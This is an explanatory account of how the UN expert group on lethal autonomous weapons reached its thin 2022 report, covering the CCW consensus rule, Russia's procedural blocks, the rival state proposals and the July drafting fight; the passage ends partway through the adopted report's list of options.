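# The 2022 report of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (CCW/GGE.1/2022/2)

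## The convention, its consensus rule and the failed mandate of December 2021

The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (CCW/GGE.1/2022/2) is a seven-page text on lethal autonomous weapons. A group open to all parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted it in Geneva on 29 July 2022. Once someone activates them, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. UN documents call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. By 2022, governments had spent about nine years discussing whether such weapons need new law. The group listed the options that delegations had put forward, restated some existing law and recommended that the talks go on, but did not answer that question.

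The group's 2022 result was thin largely because the CCW takes decisions by consensus and because a large number of states had tried and failed to obtain a mandate to negotiate at a conference in December 2021.

### The convention and its expert group

States adopted the CCW in 1980, and 125 had joined it by the end of 2021. Its restrictions are in annexed protocols, each about one kind of weapon, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Article 8 lets any High Contracting Party (a state that has joined the treaty) propose a further protocol. A conference of the parties then has to agree on the text, and the protocol binds only states that separately consent to it. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, expected any ban on autonomous weapons to take the form of such a protocol.

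A state that dislikes a protocol can therefore decline to join it, but under the CCW's consensus rule it can also stop other states from adopting it.

The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and began with informal meetings of experts. At the end of 2016 the Fifth Review Conference, a larger CCW meeting held about every five years, set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. According to *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, a page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the group's members are all the High Contracting Parties rather than a panel of specialists, and other states, international organisations, academics and campaigners may attend.

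The group's main product in these years was a set of guiding principles, ten in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun's yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), summarizes the main ones. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought, applies to LAWS. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Complying with the law requires some interaction between human and machine, which can vary in type and degree. Reviews of new weapons are an essential means of compliance. The principles are not binding, and they do not settle the difficult questions of which type and degree of interaction is needed and who answers when something goes wrong. In 2019 the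 parties also widened the group's mandate, asking it to consider, clarify and possibly develop the "normative and operational framework". The phrase could cover a treaty, a manual or a restatement of existing law, which is presumably why every camp could accept it.

### One objection is enough

In the CCW, a decision passes by consensus when no party objects. There is no vote, and a delegation that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. The GGE must conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus, under the rules of procedure of the Review Conference.

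The consensus rule lets a single delegation that opposes new rules block progress at several points without winning the argument. At the start of a session, the group cannot meet formally until it has adopted an agenda and confirmed its rules. Delegations then read through the chair's draft report and must change or remove any passage that one of them will not accept. The report goes to the High Contracting Parties, who can set the next mandate only if nobody objects. Even the chair is chosen by a written "silence procedure", in which a nominee is approved unless a party objects before the deadline.

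Russia had already tried to block work over a procedural question. In September 2020 the GGE met in a hybrid format, partly online. Russia did not take part and afterwards insisted that the meeting had "no official status". Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that the dispute contributed to a last-minute postponement of that November's annual CCW meeting, and the parties did not agree on dates and office holders for 2021 until April. Proposals on other weapons are blocked too. At the December 2021 conference about 20 countries wanted time to examine the protocol on incendiary weapons, and Ireland proposed informal consultations on it. Russia and Cuba opposed the idea, and it went no further, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

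There is still a serious case for the consensus rule. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so one made without the states that build the weapons may change little. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, points out that the United States never joined the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which other governments negotiated outside the formal UN process. It did promise in 2014 to use landmines only on the Korean Peninsula, and advocates of such treaties argue that they also put moral pressure on states that don't join. In December 2021 the US delegation defended consensus on principle, calling the practice of recognising differences and working on until they disappear "the essence of multilateralism". Acheson (2021), in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*, an editorial for the Women's International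 League for Peace and Freedom, replied that delegations treat consensus as an absolute veto, so that only the lowest common denominator can pass.

### The Belgian chair's draft

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2021, and the Sixth Review Conference in December had to decide what would follow. The group met for 20 days that year, more than in any previous year, in three sessions between August and 8 December. The Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve chaired them. Moyes (2021), in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, thought the August session had changed the debate, with delegations no longer talking past each other and the discussion now centred on a combination of prohibitions and regulations. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all others.

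Bruun describes an emerging consensus that the first tier should contain weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. Most delegations wanted "human control" as the standard for using other weapons, but Canada, Israel and the United States, among others, opposed the term. Several states wanted the report to mention the risk that targeting algorithms amplify social bias, which could make it harder to tell civilians from combatants. Russia and the United States called this premature.

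Pecsteen's draft report, which he published in November, asked the Review Conference for a political declaration recording what the group had worked out so far, and for a new mandate under which the GGE would "negotiate an instrument" from 2022 (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference*, 2021). "Instrument" could mean a protocol or something without legal force. The vagueness seems deliberate, as Pecsteen openly asked delegations to embrace "constructive ambiguity".

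The ambiguity did not produce agreement. Brazil, Chile and Mexico wanted a mandate for a legally binding instrument. The United States objected that a mandate should not prejudge its outcome, and some delegations thought the word "instrument" itself implied a preference for a treaty. India, Turkey and the United States also thought the declaration went too far and wanted to return to language that everyone had already accepted, such as the guiding principles. Austria and Ireland thought this would discard the progress made since then. Russia rejected the chair's whole plan and wanted the 2019 mandate renewed unchanged.

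On 8 December, the last day, the substantive sections were removed from the draft. The group adopted a bare minimum of paragraphs, in one of which it recorded that it had considered proposals for conclusions and recommendations but had reached no consensus. It recommended no mandate. Pecsteen turned the removed sections into a chair's summary, which a chair issues on sole responsibility and which commits no government, and annexed it to the report. According to Acheson, Russia objected the following week even to references to the summary.

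### The Sixth Review Conference

The conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021 under the French ambassador Yann Hwang. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked it for "an ambitious plan". In *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society* (2021), Peter Maurer, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called for legally binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable systems and systems designed to target people, and strictly regulate all others.

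Most accounts agree that a majority of states wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but their counts differ. Human Rights Watch lists 40 countries by name, about a third of the convention's 125 parties. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* gives 68, a little over half. The campaigners' claim of a "vast majority" relies on statements that the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement made for their members. The rival proposals had less support. Few backed a US plan to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct. Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing IHL applies, but critics answered that the problem was too urgent for stock-taking.

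A compromise text for the mandate came out of closed consultations, and the responsible committee took it up on Thursday 16 December. Nearly every speaker regretted its lack of ambition and offered to join a consensus only for the sake of compromise. Austria said that the logic of "something being better than nothing" was not very convincing here. Palestine argued that delay is not neutral, because it gives the weapons' developers more time. The conference adopted the text the next day.

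Under the mandate, the GGE is to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It can consider the convention's existing protocols as one example, as well as "other options". The group should build on its earlier conclusions, bring in legal, military and technological expertise, and report to the annual meeting of the High Contracting Parties. The group received ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

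Pecsteen's version would have had the group negotiate an instrument, so the chair could have tabled draft articles and asked for amendments, and delegations would have argued over what went in. The adopted version calls for work on "possible measures". These may include a protocol, a code of conduct or a manual, so a delegation that wants no new rules can work within this mandate as properly as one that brings a draft treaty. The mention of existing protocols gave supporters of a treaty little more than a phrase to cite. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a SIPRI chapter from a year later, Boulanin considers the text mainly a rollover of the old mandate with minor adjustments. The US representative called it "a dream mandate" for all countries because it ruled nothing out.

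The majority lost less than it might seem, because a mandate to negotiate would have left the veto in place. Russia could have blocked a finished protocol as easily as a draft report. The mandate would, however, have changed the starting point of each session and made a refusal more visible. The majority had little leverage, since the old mandate had expired and the group could not continue without a new one. But the opponents also had something to lose. The Russian Federation (2024) later described the GGE as the "optimal platform" for the subject, provided that it kept a discussion mandate and the principle of consensus.

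### Who blocked it

The accounts differ in which states they name. Bruun and Boulanin write as researchers. Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, which co-founded that campaign, want a treaty and argued for one at the talks. Human Rights Watch (2021) gave its list of states to the conference on 13 December and repeated it a week later. A Reuters dispatch published by Cyprus Mail, *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021), relies on unnamed sources who followed the talks.

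| Account | What it covers | States named |
|---|---|---|
| Bruun | GGE, December session | Russia above all |
| Boulanin | GGE, 2021 draft report | Russia, India, Cuba |
| Stop Killer Robots | GGE, last day | United States, United Kingdom, India, Russia |
| Human Rights Watch | GGE, December session | Russia, India, Israel, United States |
| Human Rights Watch | Review Conference | Russia, United States, India, Israel |
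| Cyprus Mail | Doubts about the need for a treaty | Russia, India, United States |
| Kahn | Opposition to binding limits | United States, Russia, United Kingdom, India, Israel |

The accounts disagree partly because Boulanin counts three states that opposed most elements of the draft text, while Kahn counts five that opposed a treaty. Cuba is one of Boulanin's three, but Human Rights Watch also lists it among the 40 countries that want new law, and during the conference it warned that failure to act would lead to a situation like that of nuclear weapons. Cuba may have found the draft too weak, but neither account gives its reasons.

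The consensus rule also makes it hard to tell which other states would have blocked the plan alone, because once Russia had refused all of it, none of them had to reveal whether they would. The case against the United States is still fairly strong, since it contested both the declaration and the wording of the mandate in the final session. The case against the United Kingdom and Israel is weaker. Both preferred clarifying existing law to writing new rules, but that preference does not amount to blocking a report.

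The states concerned had different reasons. Russia held that existing IHL is sufficient and does not explicitly require human involvement, though it was open to a non-binding manual or compendium. Its working paper, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), opens by welcoming the chair's search for consensus recommendations. The United States argued that autonomous weapons can be more accurate and so improve compliance with the law. In AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021), a US official rejects a legally binding instrument and recommends a voluntary code of conduct. India found the chair's paper too prescriptive and insisted that reviewing weapons is a national matter. India, Israel and Russia also wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the group's remit, against a majority who pointed out that a weapon can violate IHL without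 being lethal.

On the closing day the Swiss ambassador, Felix Baumann, read a joint statement for 16 states: Switzerland, Norway, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, South Africa, New Zealand and nine members of the European Union (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden). In the text, published by Switzerland (2021), they expressed deep disappointment with the GGE and asked for a clearer and more ambitious mandate than the one they had just accepted. They said that weapons that cannot comply with IHL are already "de facto outlawed", but conceded that states had not necessarily agreed on which weapons to regulate or how. In their sharpest passage, they said that nobody should abuse the consensus practice, and that states should use it to defend their own positions only "responsibly and seldom", after everything else has failed.

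The 16 states did not say whom they blamed. Boulanin reads the passage as a condemnation of Russia, which is plausible, although the wording fits any state that had used the consensus rule that month. Ten of the 16 are not on Human Rights Watch's list of countries calling for new law, so the irritation extended well beyond the states that wanted a treaty.

Brazil, Chile and Mexico went further in their own statement, saying they were willing to consider a route outside the CCW. One option was the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote. For the time being, however, most states said they would attend the GGE's ten days of meetings. The conference had scheduled these for 7 to 11 March and 25 to 29 July 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine eleven days before the first session began.

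## From March to July 2022: Russia's block on formal meetings and the ten proposals

The parties to the convention designated the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico as chair on 11 February 2022 (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022), which left him just over three weeks to prepare the first session. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly on 2 March to condemn the attack as aggression (Iwamoto, 2023, *Trends in Discussion on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) Regulations*). When the GGE opened five days later, Russia attended and could stop the meeting under the consensus rule.

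### Two days without an agenda

On Monday 7 March most delegations condemned the invasion in their statements, and Russia responded forcefully. According to Boulanin, Russia also called for a postponement and gave many reasons, including discrimination. It said that Western sanctions prevented some of its experts from flying directly from Moscow to Geneva, so it could not take full part. Russia refused to let the group adopt its agenda, which kept formal work from starting. The same happened on Tuesday.

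Acheson (2022) reports in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* that most delegations thought the claim ridiculous. Germany answered that Ukraine was the victim and that the sanctions followed from Russia's own illegal war. Travel from Moscow had become less convenient but not impossible, so in Germany's view Russia had chosen to send nobody from the capital. Switzerland, the host country, said it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. The United Kingdom said that COVID rules had kept it away from the Review Conference three months earlier, but that it had not held up the conference because of this. Ireland warned that the CCW's credibility problem would become a crisis if delegations went on using procedure as a weapon. New Zealand said the group's inability to handle the situation "must look increasingly bizarre" to the outside world. The French ambassador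 spoke of bombed cities and dead children in Ukraine, and insisted that he did so "clinically, coldly, without anger".

The complaint seems to have been partly true, since the direct flights had stopped. But Russia had diplomats in Geneva who spoke repeatedly, and its experts could have taken a longer route. Online participation might also have helped, but Russia had refused to recognise the partly online session of September 2020. A postponement would also have spared Russia a week of public condemnation, which may well have mattered more than the flights.

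### Three days off the record

On Wednesday 9 March Damico turned the session into an informal meeting. The rules of procedure do not govern informal meetings, so the group could hold three days of discussion without the agenda Russia had been blocking. Russia took little part, speaking only to answer remarks about Ukraine.

In exchange, the group lost its webcast and its official record. Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* says that the campaign asked for the stream to continue and Damico supported the request, but Russia blocked it. People outside Geneva, including officials in the delegations' own capitals, therefore could not follow the meeting. Acheson relied on second-hand accounts from Wednesday on, so evidence of what states said on those days is limited and comes largely from campaigners.

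In a statement on Thursday, the EU (2022) regretted the informal format and the two lost days. It said formal discussions matter because they put official views on record and let international organisations and civil society take part. The EU still called the CCW "the relevant international forum", but Acheson and Stop Killer Robots wanted states to take the subject elsewhere.

Damico seems to have had little choice, since holding out for a formal meeting would probably have used up the other three days too. The group had already spent two of its ten days for the year on whether to adopt an agenda.

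From Wednesday to Friday, delegations discussed three proposals: one from the United Kingdom, one from a group led by the United States, and one that set out a roadmap to a treaty. The sponsors had submitted them just before or during the session, so most delegations could offer only questions and first reactions. On Friday afternoon, Switzerland read out a joint statement for 23 states, which they later submitted as a working paper.

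Damico then held three rounds of informal online meetings. The first, on 26 and 27 April, dealt with how international law applies, possible prohibitions, and national reviews of new weapons (Acheson, 2022, *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward*). *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2022) covers the second, on 1 and 3 June. The third, on 27 and 29 June, dealt with risks and good practices. Most positions did not change, though in the last round the Netherlands declared support for the two-tier approach and China announced a paper of its own. The United States complained of low energy and participation (Varella and Pytlak, 2022, *Building a foundation to protect humanity*). The Philippines replied that some delegations can do little in informal meetings and that the written submissions were a better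 measure.

### Three papers that rely on existing law

These submissions eventually numbered ten, and several arrived shortly before the July session. The UN issued them as official documents on 8 and 9 August, after the session. Boulanin sorts them by whether their sponsors think existing IHL is sufficient. Three papers start from the view that it is.

The United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022) proposed that the group write a manual on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, with examples of good practice. Its models included the Montreux Document on private military companies and the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations, neither of which binds states. The annexed outline follows a weapon from the political decision to acquire it through testing and training to its use. It consists mostly of questions, such as what failure rate is acceptable in tests, whether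 a system that keeps learning needs a new legal review, and where human control must be present. Stop Killer Robots cited these questions against the British position, arguing that if they are still open, the law is not settled, and states left to themselves will answer them differently. The objection is fair, although a treaty that only required "meaningful human control" would leave most of them open too.

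*Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), by Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, contains the fullest set of voluntary measures. It combines language that the GGE had already accepted with new material. Under the paper, nobody may use a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of use in accordance with IHL. To prevent such weapons, developers must not design them to attack civilians or in a way that would always cause excessive incidental harm. They also may not design autonomous functions to conduct attacks for which no human command would be responsible. Commanders must be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as far as the law requires. The paper then lists twelve good practices for human-machine interaction, such as realistic testing and operator training, as well as measures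 against "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on civilians or on the wrong military target. Each state would apply these measures nationally, "as appropriate".

The United States presented the paper as the only result the group could realistically achieve in 2022, and France agreed that states could adopt a code of conduct that year. New Zealand objected that the text seemed to permit weapons that select targets without a human operator. The text supports this reading, since the sponsors say their principles are particularly relevant to weapons whose operator has not identified a specific target before activation. Panama asked where good practices could come from if, as the developers maintained, the weapons did not exist yet. Ireland was willing to work on codes of conduct, but only after states had agreed on prohibitions and regulations.

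Much of this dispute concerned whether a voluntary text would lead to a treaty or replace one. The United States cited the Montreux Document as proof that non-binding texts can develop the law, and said it did not regard good practices as the whole solution. Iwamoto explains that supporters of a treaty feared a voluntary text would use up the political momentum. In June Ireland asked why the design conditions, which the six had worded as things developers "must not" do, could not become general prohibitions in a treaty. The sponsors essentially replied that it was too early to decide on the form.

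Russia's working paper, *Application of International Law to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, proposes the least. According to the summary by Anand and Puscas (2023) in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russia accepts that IHL applies in full and that the right to choose weapons is not unlimited. It then describes how its armed forces comply. Soldiers study the law, the forces review draft combat documents for legality, and advisers assist commanders on specific missions. A 2001 military manual lists prohibited methods of warfare, and these stay prohibited when the weapon is autonomous. The person who orders the weapon's use is responsible for it. On this view, existing law is sufficient, and only training and good legal advice are still needed.

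In the July debate, Russia added that neither IHL nor the principles of humanity justify treating autonomous weapons as so unusual that they need their own restrictions. It also argued that these weapons have advantages because machines make no human errors and act without emotion or religious prejudice.

According to Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, the sharpest legal objections came from Cuba, which sometimes echoed Russia's procedural complaints that week. Cuba found it confusing that Russia described an autonomous weapon as one that operates without any human involvement, yet held a human accountable for its actions. It also objected to the lack of any reference to state responsibility. Russia answered that responsibility lies with the individual who decides to use the weapon. Cuba replied that a state is responsible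 for the people under its jurisdiction even when they act against its wishes. In response to the claimed advantages of autonomous weapons, Cuba's delegate said that "war in itself is a human error". Pakistan argued that such weapons lower the threshold for using force, and Nigeria argued that systems capable of changing themselves could escape human control.

On 26 July, Russia raised two doubts about the two-tier approach. It could not imagine a state deliberately developing a weapon designed to harm civilians, and it asked why the approach should cover only autonomous weapons. The first doubt does not address the main concern. Switzerland had proposed in April to ban systems whose functioning nobody can understand or whose effects nobody can predict, and a state could build such a system without ill intent. The second doubt is stronger, because the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons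 covers weapons of every kind. However, the CCW deals with weapons one kind at a time, so a rule for autonomous weapons alone would be normal there.

### Seven papers that ask for new limits

Four of the other papers openly call for a treaty. Chile and Mexico submitted a paper of draft prohibitions and regulations that they had first introduced in August 2021. They wanted constant human supervision and rules covering a weapon's whole life, starting with development, whereas IHL traditionally concentrates on use.

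Argentina and nine other states' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes that the GGE recall its earlier understandings, write the common ground into its report, and recommend a mandate to negotiate. Nine of the ten sponsors also signed *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), a proposal by Argentina and ten other states to add a sixth protocol to the CCW's existing five. Its seven articles include rules on weapon reviews and risk mitigation, an annual conference of the parties, and yearly reports on compliance. States would have to regulate the systems they did not ban so "that meaningful human control is retained", as the Philippine News Agency quotes the draft. The Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva presented the protocol as compatible with voluntary measures, which states could put in an annex.

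The Non-Aligned Movement (2022), a large bloc of mostly developing countries, asked through Venezuela for a mandate focused on a legally binding instrument and said voluntary measures cannot replace one. It wants all weapons to remain under "the direct control and supervision of humans at all times". Read literally, that might rule out some missile defences already in service. The paper also doesn't reliably show what each member would accept. India, a member, doubted in June that negotiations would make it any easier to agree on definitions.

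Argentina and 22 other states (2022) turned the statement that Switzerland had read out in March into a paper. They proposed prohibiting systems that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements, and limiting the rest. Boulanin counts the paper as an express call for a binding instrument, but the sponsors wrote only of "multilaterally agreed rules, limits and other measures". The looser wording presumably helped to attract 23 signatories.

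Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) set out the two-tier approach in the most detail. Under the first tier, states would outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control" and outside a responsible chain of command. Under the second, they would allow other lethal systems on conditions. A legal review must come first. Commanders must understand a weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards, and must limit its targets, area and time of operation. Humans must approve any substantial change to the mission and be able to switch the weapon off, "unless technically not feasible", which is a generous exception. The word "completely" also narrows the first tier considerably, because a government could argue that some human control remains when a commander launches a weapon and leaves it to find its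 own targets. Canada objected that weapons that cannot comply with IHL are already illegal, so the sponsors should have written that states "must" not develop or use them, rather than "should" not.

China divided the field in a similar way, into unacceptable and acceptable systems. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), an unacceptable system has five characteristics:

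- it carries a lethal payload;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns from its environment and extends its abilities beyond what humans expected.

China proposed a legal instrument against unacceptable autonomous weapons, modeled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. It would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable systems. Canada worried that the stress on lethality would leave non-lethal weapons unregulated. China answered that the five characteristics belong together and that nobody should single one out.

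Given that answer, the ban would cover very little. It would not cover a weapon that kills indiscriminately and without human control, as long as the weapon had an off switch. Such a weapon would not count as acceptable either, because acceptable systems always remain under human control and follow IHL. Austria had remarked in June that no military wants weapons it cannot control. If so, a ban on China's terms would require the major powers to give up almost nothing.

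### Where the papers agreed

Anand and Puscas found that every proposal they compared recognizes, explicitly or implicitly, that IHL applies fully. The Non-Aligned Movement takes the same view in its paper, which they did not cover. Most of the proposals also name the same three rules: attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. Under the proposals, humans also remain responsible for the use of force. None of these points went far beyond the 2019 guiding principles.

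The two-tier approach was a newer point of agreement. Even the United States said in July that its proposal and the two-tier approach were not mutually exclusive. But the sponsors drew the line between the tiers in very different places.

| Paper | Systems to rule out | Form of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| US-led six | Incapable of use in accordance with IHL | Voluntary principles restating existing law |
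| Argentina and 22 other states | Too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal requirements | Multilateral rules, legal form left open |
| Non-Aligned Movement | By implication, anything outside direct human control and supervision | Binding instrument |
| Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden | Fully autonomous, completely outside human control and a chain of command | State commitments, legal form left open |
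| China | All five characteristics at once | Binding instrument |

The papers were most alike in the practical limits they proposed for weapons that would remain legal. The US-led group of six states lists measures to limit the types of target and the "duration, geographical scope, and scale" of an operation. The 23 states list the same limits in almost the same words, and the seven European states have a similar list. The six states treat these limits as optional ways to reduce risk, while the 23 want them to be agreed international rules. Damico built the draft report for July from overlaps like these.

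## The July 2022 session: what was cut from the draft and what the report says

The group adopted its agenda on Monday 25 July, four and a half months late, which allowed it to meet formally again. Boulanin notes that Russia had sent a full delegation this time. In his programme of work, Damico reserved Monday for the proposals and most of the remaining time for adopting a report. He had already tabled a first draft, which UN documents call CRP.1.

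### The draft of 25 July

Iwamoto gives the draft's central paragraphs in Japanese translation. Paragraph 17 of Damico's draft would prohibit states from possessing, developing, deploying or using an autonomous weapon if its design or use makes it impossible to anticipate or control the effects of an attack as IHL requires. It would also prohibit a weapon that carries out attacks for which the human command using it would not be responsible.

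Paragraph 18 dealt with limits. States should take measures throughout a weapon's life against unintended engagements and civilian harm. They should restrict the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, for example by building in a self-destruct mechanism. Operators should have enough information and authority to decide on the use of force. States should also assess risks from the design stage on, and reduce bias in the AI and "automation bias", operators' tendency to trust a machine too readily.

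Damico came closest to defining human control in paragraph 19. He proposed that complying with IHL requires good-faith human judgement based on the information available at the time, and operators who can make and control decisions to use force. Paragraph 20 made states responsible for wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons, including what members of their armed forces do or fail to do with them. The last two conclusions covered legal reviews of new weapons and a list of topics for future measures.

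Much of this came from the US-led paper. Damico's two prohibitions closely follow the paper's conditions for weapon design, and his limits resemble its measures against unintended engagements. In effect, he tried Ireland's June idea of turning the design conditions into general prohibitions. The choice was probably tactical, since the United States and its partners could hardly reject their own language.

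### Objections from both directions

The first long argument was over whether to call the CCW "the" or "an" appropriate forum for the subject. Damico had written in paragraph 15 that it "remains the appropriate forum", whereas the 2019 guiding principles say "an". Moyes (2022), in *Comments by Richard Moyes, Article 36*, traced the change to the paper by the seven European states and asked whether they really meant to reopen a principle that the group had adopted by consensus. The United States and others were content with "an", but Argentina, France, India and South Korea insisted on "the". The wording mattered because opponents of a move to the UN General Assembly could have cited "the" in their support.

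On Wednesday delegations went through the conclusions. In paragraph 16, the group "endorsed" the measures that followed. Some delegations argued that the group had no authority to endorse anything and proposed "considered" instead.

Russia called the prohibitions premature. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose the form and method. China supported rules on controllable use if they took account of national circumstances such as level of technology. On Thursday, India proposed deleting the list of topics for future measures because nobody had agreed on the measures, but Uruguay wanted to keep the list.

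Boulanin names Russia, Cuba and, to some extent, India as critical of most of the text. Cuba's reasons were almost certainly different from Russia's, because on Tuesday the Cuban delegate pointed out that two thirds of the delegations in the room wanted a legally binding instrument.

Several supporters of a treaty wanted deletions too. Chile and Mexico asked Damico to remove "good faith", which they feared could become an excuse for avoiding accountability. They also objected to "unintended engagements", and the ICRC confirmed that IHL has no such term. Pakistan wanted to drop the passages on risk assessment and legal reviews. It warned that a list of precautions gives the impression that states can use these weapons lawfully, a question the group had not answered (Acheson, 2022, *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems*). Ireland objected that prohibitions amounting to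 "weapons that are illegal are illegal" would not satisfy the mandate or the public.

Ireland had a point, because the first prohibition rests on what IHL already requires, so a government could accept it without giving up any weapon it considers lawful. But Damico had extended the rule beyond use to development and possession, which was controversial. Japan wanted the group to agree on use first and discuss the rest later. Argentina wanted to add acquisition and transfer. Chile and Mexico proposed also banning weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, anticipate and explain, and Switzerland suggested adding "understood" to the existing text.

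Other amendments were more technical. The United Kingdom wanted to call precautions in attack a "requirement", since not every state recognises them as a principle of IHL. The United States asked for wording about the planning and conduct of attacks, because commanders make many targeting decisions before anyone activates a weapon.

The draft might therefore have lost some passages even without Russia. Still, most critics proposed wording they could accept, and Boulanin describes the discussions as intense but generally constructive. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*, Russia opposed including any prohibitions or regulations in the text. That position left Damico little room to negotiate.

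Russia, sometimes joined by Cuba and India, also used up time with procedural complaints. The United Nations' speaker log for Tuesday afternoon, *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2022), shows that Russia spoke ten times, for about 31 minutes of a meeting lasting two hours and 40 minutes. Pakistan also spoke ten times, for about 22 minutes, so the number of speeches does not prove obstruction. Russia's actions on Thursday and Friday are better evidence of it.

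### Who may speak, and what happened in March

On Thursday morning a speaker for a non-governmental organisation (NGO) asked the group to mention human rights law in the report. Russia interrupted with a point of order. Rule 49 of the rules of procedure allows NGOs to attend public meetings and make oral statements on matters in which they have special competence. Russia took this to mean that NGOs may speak but may not propose changes to a document. Several delegations replied that they could not remember a meeting where NGOs had been unable to comment on a draft report.

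Damico ruled that the group's practice allowed NGOs to participate fully and that rule 49 did not imply the restriction. When Russia persisted, he treated its objection as an appeal against his ruling, which meant that Russia needed consensus to overturn it. Many states supported Damico, so he found that there was no such consensus and let the NGO speak. Acheson (2022) reports in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* that India backed Russia's attempt to restrict civil society.

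That afternoon the group argued over how the report should describe that year's meetings. Russia wanted it to say that nobody had objected to holding most of the March session informally, though almost every other delegation had objected for two days. Russia also wanted the report to list 25 and 26 July as the only dates on which the group had discussed substance. Others answered that they had discussed substance in March and on every day of the July session. The United States suggested that the report explain why the format had been informal, but Russia refused.

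The dispute was partly about blame, but it also affected the proposals' standing, because a government can more easily dismiss ideas that the group never formally discussed.

### Friday 29 July

Damico spent Friday in bilateral meetings. Stop Killer Robots says he asked states to talk informally with "certain states, including Russia". These talks decided the outcome, and because they were private, it is not clear which delegation demanded which deletion. Russia's opposition to the whole set of conclusions is well documented. For Cuba and India, the only evidence is Boulanin's general description and the few objections they made in public.

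At 17:15 Damico presented a new draft that no longer included the prohibitions, the limits or the reference to risks. Less than an hour of the formal session remained, and delegations spent much of it discussing how to get more time. Damico then released the interpreters and moved the meeting to a room without a webcast or recording. The United Nations' *Session Program* (2022) lists the group in Room XXVI from 18:00 to 21:00.

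Russia immediately asked for the NGOs to leave. Acheson (2022) explains in *Road to nowhere* that Russia regarded the late meeting as informal, but counters that NGOs had attended similar night meetings when the group adopted its reports in 2018 and 2019. Stop Killer Robots counted thirteen states that spoke against the demand, including the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. Damico upheld his ruling from the day before.

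Russia then refused to reopen any part of the text, even, according to Stop Killer Robots, to correct grammatical errors. The other delegations could accept the draft as it stood or end the session without a report. They accepted it at 22:00. In the last paragraph, the group notes that it adopted the report "as orally amended", so at least some change, presumably minor, was still possible that evening.

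### The adopted text, paragraph by paragraph

The final United Nations document has 21 numbered paragraphs, 15 of which cover the mandate, the participants and the meetings. It lists 73 parties to the convention as participants.

According to paragraph 5, the chair opened the session on 7 March, and the group "held its meetings in an informal format" from 9 to 11 March. The group gives no reason for the informal format and does not mention 8 March. It included neither the sentence Russia wanted about the absence of objections nor the explanation the United States wanted. A careful reader can still tell from paragraph 6 that something had gone wrong, because the group reports adopting its agenda on 25 July.

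In paragraph 14, the group says it discussed the proposals in plenary meetings on 25 and 26 July and then considered its draft report until 29 July. This is close to what Russia had asked for, and it is formally correct, since Damico's programme placed the work from Tuesday under the agenda item "Adoption of the report". But delegations also used that item to debate which weapons to ban, which the paragraph doesn't mention.

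The conclusions begin with paragraph 16, where the group repeats its mandate with a small change. The Review Conference had asked it to "elaborate" possible measures by consensus, and the group reports that it "discussed the elaboration" of them, which describes the year's work fairly accurately.

Paragraph 17 lists what delegations had proposed:

- legally binding instruments within the CCW;
- a non-binding instrument;
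- clarity on how to implement existing obligations, in particular IHL;
- prohibitions and regulations on the basis of IHL;
- no further legal measures.

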